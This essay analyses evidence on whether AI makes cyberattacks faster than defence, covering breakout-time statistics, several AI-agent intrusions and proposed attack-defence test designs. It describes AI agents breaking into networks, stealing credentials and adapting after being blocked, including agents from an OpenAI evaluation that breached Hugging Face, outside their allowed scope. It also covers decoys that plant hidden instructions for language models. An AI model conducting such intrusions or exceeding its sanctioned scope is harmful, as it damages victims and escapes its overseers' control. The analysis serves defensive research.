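Maschmeyer (2026), who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that AI automation will help the defence more than the attack. Attackers rely on deception to get into a system and manipulate it unnoticed, while defenders have to detect them. He argues that language models suit the defender's job better because they are good at recognising patterns and poor at originality and cunning. He accepts that AI lets attackers do more in less time, but doubts that it makes them more likely to achieve what they want undetected.

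He expects this "Automation Gap" to widen as the stakes rise. The organisations with the most to lose tend to be large, and large networks produce more data for an AI defender to learn from. These organisations also attract the attackers for whom cunning matters most.

In the race model, his argument means that an attacker's use of AI shortens the defender's time as well as the attacker's. Suppose AI cuts an attack from 100 hours to 64 but makes it so noisy that the defender needs 50 hours instead of 100. The attacker's chance of winning falls from 50% to 44%, even though the defender uses no AI.

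The cases Maschmeyer cites are less conclusive than the argument. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in an attack on about 30 targets and breached only a few. But nobody knows how many it would have breached by hand. In the other case, a small group used AI to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government. It needed more than 1,000 prompts, which made human typing a bottleneck, and Maschmeyer points out that human hackers had stolen over 15 times as much from the same government a month earlier. The amount stolen depends on what the compromised machines store, so this comparison is weak evidence about skill.

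CNAS warns that the advantage could instead go to attackers, although it considers the outcome open. It cites the cost of running the strongest AI across a whole network, the prospect of fully automated attacks, and AI's unreliability. A defender whose AI fails may take down its own services, while an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can try again. Maschmeyer also starts from AI's unreliability but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he has in mind a state that wants one particular file. It can't use an agent that breaks into the wrong company or makes up the data it was supposed to steal. A ransomware gang can tolerate such failures, and Maschmeyer expects AI to help criminals considerably against small organisations with weak defences.

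Booz Allen's report adds that attackers have so far adopted AI faster than governments and companies. This is compatible with Maschmeyer's theory, which assumes that both sides adopt it. In *AI in Cyber Conflict*, a summer 2026 article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he predicts a short period in which attackers benefit from slow defenders, followed by a lasting defensive advantage. He makes this forecast conditional on faster patching, so the months-long installation times are a problem for it. Better detection of flaws would help attackers if defenders still took two months to install the fixes.

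The 2026 test results count against his premise that AI becomes less useful as the work moves from finding flaws to exploiting them. GPT-6 Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system. Several models also completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network, which makes fully automated attacks, which CNAS fears, more plausible. However, no defender was monitoring that network, so the test didn't measure whether the models can deceive one.

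Tests with a defender fit Maschmeyer's view better. Some of the AI defenders that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested slowed or stopped an AI attacker, although another locked itself out, which is the kind of failure that CNAS worries about. Maschmeyer also counts the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as support, since the company detected it with the help of AI. But none of the tests compared AI attackers with human ones against the same defenders, which is the comparison that matters most for his theory. If defenders detected AI attackers no sooner than human ones, the case for an automation gap would be much weaker.

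### A joint test

Siddik's July 2026 review found no common measure for the speed of attack and defence, and no human-paced baseline to compare with the reported speed of AI-assisted defence. It also found no demonstration that defensive systems keep up with autonomous attacks under comparable conditions. A joint test could provide a common measure by timing both sides on the same network, starting from the same event.

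The evaluator would build identical copies of a network with ordinary traffic and a steady supply of false alarms, and randomly assign teams to the four conditions in the race table. Defenders would not know whether or when an attack was coming. Both clocks would start when the attacker first gained access. A run would end when the attacker reached a goal set in advance or the defender contained the intrusion. The evaluator would confirm either outcome by probing the machines instead of trusting either side's report. Runs would have to last for days, including nights and weekends, so that slow attacks don't count as failures. A manager responsible for lost service would approve shutdowns, and every defender would have the same limit on unnecessary shutdowns.

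The common measure could then be the number of runs the attacker wins divided by the number the defender wins. If both sides' times are exponentially distributed, this ratio equals the defender's mean time divided by the attacker's, so it directly measures their relative speed. In the invented race, it is 1 without AI, 1.56 when only the attacker has AI, and 0.78 when both do. With other distributions, the ratio still shows which side tends to win, but not how many times faster one side is.

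An evaluator who counts wins would need about 1,000 runs in each condition to distinguish a 44% chance of winning from 50% by the usual statistical standards, and about 300 to distinguish 50% from 61%. AI systems can play each other that often, but human teams can't, so with people it makes more sense to analyse the logged times of alerts, verdicts and containment, which carry more information than a list of winners. In every run the loser's clock stops before the loser has finished, so the evaluator should treat that time as a minimum, as with any other unfinished attempt.

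Patching needs a separate version of the test. The evaluator tells both sides at the same moment about a flaw in software that the network uses. The attacker is timed until the first break-in through that flaw, and the defender until every machine runs a fix that passes hidden tests and leaves the services working. The network should have realistic rules about restarts, or the test will leave out most of the delay in patching.

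Both versions should also run at two attack rates, such as 10 and 20 a month, against a defence team of the same size. If each attack takes longer to contain at the higher rate, multiplying the damage from a single attack by the number of attacks would understate the total.

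## Checking test results against real intrusions

Records of real intrusions reflect conditions that a test network leaves out, such as defenders who aren't expecting an attack, attackers who risk prison, and long periods of inactivity. They can therefore show whether real operations are getting shorter. It is much harder to tell from them whether AI is the reason, because nobody carries out the same intrusion both with and without AI.

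The records are also incomplete. Investigators see only the intrusions that somebody noticed and asked them to examine, and they reconstruct the times mostly from the victim's logs. As in the Capita case, timing usually starts at first access, so the records leave out any time that AI saved during preparation.

### Breakout and data-theft times

The best-known figures come from two security companies. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another system. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, measures the time from first access to data theft. For the fastest quarter of intrusions, this fell from 285 minutes to 72 in a year.

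The 27-second record shows little about the trend, because the fastest breakout time tends to fall as a company records more intrusions. If breakout times followed the race model's exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, the fastest breakout among just 64 intrusions would take 27 seconds on average.

The drop from 285 minutes to 72 may also reflect a change in fewer intrusions than it seems to. The figure is presumably the time by which a quarter of intrusions had reached data theft. An earlier Unit 42 article reports that about one in five intrusions in 2024 reached that point in under an hour. If the two years' cases are comparable, only about another five in every hundred had to become that fast for the figure to fall to 72 minutes. The other three quarters might not have changed.

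People sometimes exaggerate the trend by mixing measures. In remarks published by Truth in IT, a Unit 42 speaker says that the time to data theft used to average nine or ten days and "dropped to 72 minutes". That would make attacks at least 180 times as fast, but the earlier figure is an average over all intrusions and the later one is for the fastest quarter. Unit 42 also simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage and reached data theft in 25 minutes, which it called a hundredfold increase in speed. The average in 2024 was two days, about 115 times as long, but a laboratory run with no real victim is a poor match for an average of real cases. The simulation was at most 2.4 times as fast as the fastest fifth of real intrusions that year.

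### Other reasons for the fall

News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) reports that AI made attacks four times faster in a year. The fourfold figure is 285 divided by 72, so it includes the effect of everything else that changed between the two years.

If AI had been involved in a random tenth of intrusions in 2025 and had made breakout instantaneous in all of them, CrowdStrike's average breakout time would have fallen only from 98 minutes to 88. For AI to explain the whole fall, it would have had to be involved in at least 70% of intrusions. It seems unlikely that AI agents were involved in that many. According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions involving agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, so such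 intrusions were probably even rarer in 2025. But attackers may also have asked chatbots for advice, which leaves no trace on the victim's machines.

A change in technique could lower the average breakout time even if no technique gets faster. Suppose breakout takes 120 minutes when intruders use malware and 10 minutes when they log on with a stolen password. If the share of intruders using passwords rises from 20% to 83%, the average falls from 98 minutes to 29. The 120 and 10 are invented, but stolen passwords and similar methods are common. News Anyway reports that misused credentials and social engineering (tricking people) accounted for 65% of initial access in the more than 750 incidents behind Unit 42's 2026 report.

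Targets have changed too. The Unit 42 speaker describes a theft by the group ShinyHunters, who used an AI-generated voice to trick a company's help desk into giving them an account. Within 40 seconds of getting in, they were downloading records from Salesforce, an online service where companies keep customer data. AI helped them get the account, but the 40 seconds don't include that step. They could start downloading so quickly because the account already had access to the data, so they had no network to explore.

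The largest reduction in these figures may not require AI. iXBT reports that the median time for one criminal group to pass its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a roughly 1,300-fold reduction. People don't negotiate a sale in 22 seconds, so the groups probably agree on the transfer beforehand and use ordinary software to carry it out.

Better detection can also make attackers look faster, because slower intruders get caught and drop out of the average. Without any defence, ten intruders who would reach the data after one day, two days and so on up to ten take 5.5 days on average. If defenders start to catch everyone still at work after three days, only the three fastest intruders steal anything, and the average falls to two days even though no intruder has sped up.

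The mix of cases that investigators see is changing quickly. Palo Alto Networks was detecting about ten times as many incidents as four months earlier, according to UA.News' *Palo Alto Networks reports tenfold rise in incidents*. If the new incidents differ from the old ones, averages from before and after the increase cover different kinds of attack.

An increase in the number of attackers can shorten a measured time even if each attacker works at the same pace. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes a network of decoy machines that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses to study attackers. The median time until first contact with a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Having eleven times as many attackers scanning the internet independently would be enough to produce this drop, because the first would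 arrive about eleven times sooner.

The companies that publish these figures also profit from them. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that if attackers use agents for 90% of an attack, defenders must use them for 90% of their own work, and it recommends the company's products for the purpose. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at which cases and measures a company publicises, though not to distrust the timestamps, which come from logs. Statements against a company's commercial interest are more credible. For example, a researcher told IT Brew that an autonomous campaign Unit 42 uncovered had got "some basic data" from a couple of organisations and was not the "silver bullet" that everybody was looking for.

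### Counting commands

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42 in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard hacking tools. The Jerusalem Post's article on the report, *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*, says that the attackers can enter more than 800 commands in 140 minutes, "or one every 1.4 seconds", while a person takes 23.9 seconds per command.

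Those numbers are inconsistent, because 800 commands in 140 minutes is one every 10.5 seconds. At one every 1.4 seconds, the agent would have finished in under 19 minutes. The headline's 1,600% comes from dividing 23.9 by 1.4, which gives 17, but dividing by 10.5 gives only 2.3.

Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, gives enough detail to explain most of the discrepancy. The 140 minutes are the AI operator's active time, spread over two days. The 800 commands are unique ones, so the total may exclude repeats. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control, so the 1.4 seconds is probably the median gap while the AI was in control.

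| Figure | What it measures | Seconds per command |
|---|---|---|
| 800 unique commands in 140 minutes | Average over the active time in one attack | 10.5 |
| 1.4 seconds | Probably the median gap under AI control | 1.4 |
| 23.9 seconds | Median gap under human control | 23.9 |
| Over 8,000 commands in 12 days | Average over a different campaign, including all pauses | Up to 130 |

A median gap of 1.4 seconds and an average of 10.5 can both be correct if the agent works in bursts. For example, if 700 gaps last 1.4 seconds and the other 100 last 74 seconds, the total is about 140 minutes. During the long gaps, the agent might be waiting for a scan or a person's instructions, or working out what to do next.

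The ratio of 17 compares typical gaps, so it ignores the long pauses. The ratio of 2.3 counts the AI's long pauses but not people's, because it uses a median for people, so it is probably too low. A fair comparison would use the average gap for both, measured on similar tasks. The tasks should be similar because attackers may let the agent run routine commands and take over when something difficult comes up. People would then look slow partly because they did the harder work.

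Even a fair ratio would measure the speedup only for the commands, not for the whole attack. Suppose an attack lasted 30 hours, the AI was active for 140 minutes of it, and the rest would have taken the same time without AI. If a person would have taken 17 times as long over the commands, the whole attack would have lasted about 67 hours, so the AI made it 2.2 times as fast. If the ratio was 2.3, the attack would have lasted about 33 hours, a speedup of 1.1. Both results also assume that a person would have needed the same commands, but an expert might reach the same point with 100 well-chosen commands where an agent tries 800.

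The speed at which an attacker issues commands can have little effect on how long an attack takes. The agent in the 12-day campaign issued over 8,000 commands, yet the campaign lasted longer than the attack on Capita, which took less than nine days.

The human figure is also uncertain. One command every 23.9 seconds is about 150 an hour, but CrowdStrike estimates that people usually manage a few dozen an hour and that agents can run about 1,500. The two companies' figures for people differ severalfold, perhaps because only one excludes long pauses.

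Measurements of AI attackers' speed can also be circular. Dropzone AI describes a decoy system run by Palisade Research that confirmed three AI agents among 12.4 million interactions. The researchers used two signs: the visitor obeyed a hidden instruction meant for language models, and it replied in under 1.5 seconds. If investigators use short reply times to decide which sessions are AI, those sessions will be fast by definition, and slow agents will be counted as people.

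### Ten hours against ten days

A report on one real intrusion comes closer to measuring a whole operation. In September 2026, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* described a ransomware attack in which a person directed several AI agents through a company's network in less than 10 hours. The agents mapped the company's internal services, searched its code for passwords, took over its system for storing secrets and stole keys to its cloud services. They also tried to plant backdoors, but the company's rules for approving code changes stopped them.

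Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need around two weeks to achieve the same impact. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* reports that a few days earlier Sam Rubin, who heads the unit, estimated at least 10 days for what appears to be the same attack. The two estimates may be the same, since two weeks contain ten working days, but the speedup depends heavily on whether one counts working days or calendar days.

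| Estimate without AI | How it is counted | Hours | Ratio to 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or two weeks | Ten working days of eight hours | 80 | 8 |
| 10 days | Calendar days | 240 | 24 |
| Two weeks | Calendar days | 336 | 34 |

The end-to-end speedup compares the elapsed time of the human attack with that of the AI-assisted one. If people worked nine to five from a Monday to the Friday of the following week, 272 hours would pass, and an AI-assisted attacker who took 10 hours would be about 27 times faster. The attacker would gain a factor of 8 by doing 80 hours' work in 10, and a further factor of 3.4 by not stopping for nights or the weekend. A criminal group working in shifts could get the second gain without any AI.

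The factor of 8 also mixes speed with the number of workers. Unit 42 compares the attack's impact to a coordinated effort by multiple red teams, and the attacker ran several agents in parallel. If the estimate assumes three teams of four people working for 80 hours each, the attack would have replaced 960 hours of labour. That total matters for an attacker's budget, but dividing it by 10 wouldn't give a speedup, because the twelve people would have worked at the same time.

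Most importantly, the two weeks is an estimate by people who know how long professional tests take, not a time anyone observed. Testers have to agree on what they may touch, avoid damage, look for as many flaws as possible and write a report, while a criminal can stop looking after finding one route to the money. This attacker did have an agent write an 80-page report on the company's security, but a criminal working by hand would probably not have written one.

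The right baseline is a human criminal who went through several layers of a company's systems, as this intruder did, but Unit 42 doesn't give a time for one. It does report an average time to data theft of two days in 2024, a lower baseline that would make the speedup about 5. A quarter of intrusions now reach data theft within 72 minutes, so 10 hours isn't unusually fast. But many of those intruders probably took whatever was easiest to reach.

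The 10 hours may also leave out work, because the published timeline begins when the attacker breached a public part of the network and excludes any time spent choosing the victim and building the agents. The evidence that AI did the work is reasonably good but incomplete. During ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed that AI did it, and they may have had a reason to exaggerate, but investigators also found scripts and files typical of AI agents. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026), describes the attack as "human-directed", with AI organising the tactical work delegated to it.

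### Automation and volume

Other well-known cases show that AI did much of the work or that attackers reached many victims, which commentators often treat as evidence of speed. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign mentioned earlier, which Anthropic attributes to a group it calls GTG-1002, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. That share doesn't show that the campaign was faster, because an AI could do 90% of an operation and take as long as people would have.

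If the share is a share of the working time, it sets a rough upper limit on the speedup. By Amdahl's law, the speedup could be at most 5- to 10-fold, and less if the operation also involved waiting. If it is a share of the number of actions, it doesn't set that limit, because the people might have done the few slowest actions themselves.

The case does show a large-scale operation. A team that does only a fifth of the work can direct about five times as many operations with the same staff, provided the staff can divide their share of the work among them. Investigators would need the start and end times for all 30 targets to find out whether the operation against each one took less time.

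In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries. The attacker exploited weak passwords and exposed log-on pages rather than new flaws, and tended to give up on well-defended networks. The campaign lasted about 38 days, or about one firewall every hour and a half on average. That average doesn't show how long each break-in took. It is also unclear how many firewalls the attacker would have broken into with an ordinary password-guessing program instead of AI.

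Unit 42 found another such campaign in August and September 2026. According to Elbalad News' *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتحول إلى سلاح للتجسس الإلكتروني*, one person or a small team used an adapted version of the AI tool Cairn to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and obtained access or information in at least ten. The operators chose the targets and goals, and the tool ran many attempts in parallel. This is better evidence of throughput than a count of targets because it includes successes, but it lacks a comparison with what the same operators could have done by hand.

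Reported times for the same tool can also differ widely. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that an AI framework called ARTEX can get from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an intruder who used ARTEX to take over about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before being detected. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first covers an early part of an attack and the second a much longer stretch. But quoting only the three-hour figure would mislead readers about how long such attacks last.

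### How long defenders took

Researchers can also check the defender's times against field records. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible.

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 actions, and said that this took hours instead of days. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* adds that doing it by hand wasn't practical, so the figure for manual work is again an estimate. At one minute per action, one person would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to review the log. Finishing in days would therefore require a team or a way to skip most of the log. The AI models that the company tried first refused to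 process the attack code, so the reported hours should include the time it spent switching to a model on its own machines.

The time was saved on real work, but it is unclear whether this shortened the response. Reconstructing an attack faster helps contain it if defenders are waiting to learn which passwords to change. If they have already shut the intruder out, they only learn sooner what happened.

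Armadin (2026), which sells automated attacks for testing, announced an exercise with the same gap. Over three days, its agents attacked a real institution while an AI system from another company, TENEX.ai, investigated 101,169 alerts and reconstructed the attack. Armadin says this would have taken five analysts about 2,400 hours, but no analysts did the work for comparison.

In September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to enter the ticketing system of DIVD, a Dutch institute that helps organisations fix vulnerabilities, and then left the next steps to AI agents. iXBT reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare its first response and another nine hours to contain the attack. Detection took about 1% of the total time, so faster detection would have saved at most 19 minutes, while halving the time to the first response would have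 saved nine and a half hours. One incident isn't enough to tell how common this is, but Capita's defenders also detected their intruder within minutes and then took days to act.

iXBT also gives field data on the race over published flaws. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attempt to exploit it fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 in 2025. The median time to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting rose from 32 days to 43. These come from different studies and cover different flaws, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The trends do suggest that attackers were gaining time while defenders were losing it, though a growing number of flaws to fix could explain the defenders' delay without any change in how fast they handle each one.

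### Worms were already fast

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the idea that AI has brought attacks to "machine speed". In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that earlier worms spread rapidly without AI. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled its victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

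Hutchins adds that language models are among the slowest forms of automation, since WannaCry could infect hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. He also thinks that most criminals have little reason to adopt AI when they can buy reliable ordinary tools, and that news coverage makes AI attacks seem much more common than they are. He cites PromptLock, which security companies described as the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

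This is a strong objection to treating short times as a sign of AI. A script could easily achieve a breakout in 27 seconds. But worms were fast because each one repeated a fixed method on machines with the same weakness. When the method failed, the worm could only move on to another machine.

When a defence blocks an AI agent, the agent can quickly try another tactic. In a campaign against medical organisations in Argentina that CrowdStrike investigated, an agent changed its tactic 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had obtained five password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords, from the server that controls log-ons. A person might have reacted equally well, but perhaps not within half a minute, and only if they were working at the time.

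One of AWS's decoys recorded this kind of behaviour in more detail. The decoy offered tools that an agent couldn't have known in advance. An agent read their descriptions, used one correctly to steal planted credentials and tried five ways of copying out data, changing its approach when they failed. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Computertrends reports AWS's view that a fixed script could have matched the pace but couldn't have used unfamiliar tools, and that a person would have needed hours to understand them. AWS has only moderate confidence that the agent was acting on its own, and the time a person would have needed is an estimate.

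The timing within those 12.7 minutes supports both sides. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. That is very quick for a large language model, so the agent may have been running ready-made code at those points. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. Ordinary software probably supplied most of the speed, as Hutchins would expect, while the AI made it possible to continue after a failure.

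Recovery time would be a better measure than commands per second of how well an attacker adapts to failure. It runs from when a line of attack fails until the attacker starts another that could work. A worm's recovery time on a single machine is infinite, because it has no other method. A person's might be ten minutes during the day and ten hours at night. If an attack hits six such failures, cutting the average recovery time from two hours to one minute saves almost 12 hours, even if commands run no faster.

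### A better field study

The main thing missing from this evidence is a comparison of similar intrusions with and without AI. An incident-response company could assemble one from its own cases. It would match each AI-assisted intrusion with ones without AI in which the attacker got in by the same technique, had the same goal, attacked the same type of target and faced similar monitoring. This would avoid comparing, for example, a theft from an online customer database with ransomware on a factory network. The cases should also come from the same few months, so that general changes in crime affect both groups.

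Investigators would have to decide which intrusions involved AI without considering their speed. AI agents often leave evidence such as notes on their reasoning inside scripts, or structured files for passing information between sessions. One analyst could classify the cases from this evidence while another, who doesn't know the classification, works out the times. Uncertain cases would go in a third category, so that hidden AI use doesn't make the two groups look more alike than they are.

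For every stage, the study would record when work started, when it stopped and what the attacker was waiting for. The victim's logs can't supply all of this, but the attackers' own records sometimes can. CrowdStrike found several groups' agent files in directories the attackers had left open on the internet, and AWS's decoys captured requests in which agents included records of their own campaigns. These records might show how long the attackers spent preparing and when an agent was waiting for a person. But they come from careless attackers, who may not be typical.

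The study should also include intrusions that defenders stopped. It would count each one as taking at least as long as it had run before containment, as a laboratory test does with unfinished attempts. Leaving them out would repeat the problem in the ten-intruder example, where better detection made the average attacker look faster.

Matching can't remove every difference, because the groups that adopt AI first may already be faster than the rest. Following the same groups over time would help. Suppose one group's time to data theft falls from 20 hours to 8 after it adopts AI, while similar groups without AI go from 20 hours to 12 over the same period. Comparing the first group before and after adoption gives a speedup of 2.5. But that group would probably have reached 12 hours without AI, so the estimated speedup from AI is 1.5.

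Smaller speedups take more cases to detect. Suppose 95% of comparable intrusions take between one-seventh of the typical time and seven times the typical time. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fourfold speedup would take about ten intrusions of each kind, while detecting a speedup of 1.5 would take nearly 100. A company with 750 incidents a year could probably detect the fourfold speedup, but after matching on technique, goal and target, it might have to pool its cases with competitors' to detect the smaller one. An outside body that doesn't sell security products could pool the cases and publish the full range of times instead of only the fastest.

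Decoys are a cheaper way to get matched targets. Researchers could put hundreds of identical decoy networks online, with the same weaknesses and planted data, and time every intruder who gets in. To help identify AI agents without relying on their speed, researchers could hide instructions that only a language model would follow. Intruders would still choose whether to use AI, and careful ones might recognise the decoy and leave. But those who stayed would all face the same network, which real incidents can't guarantee.
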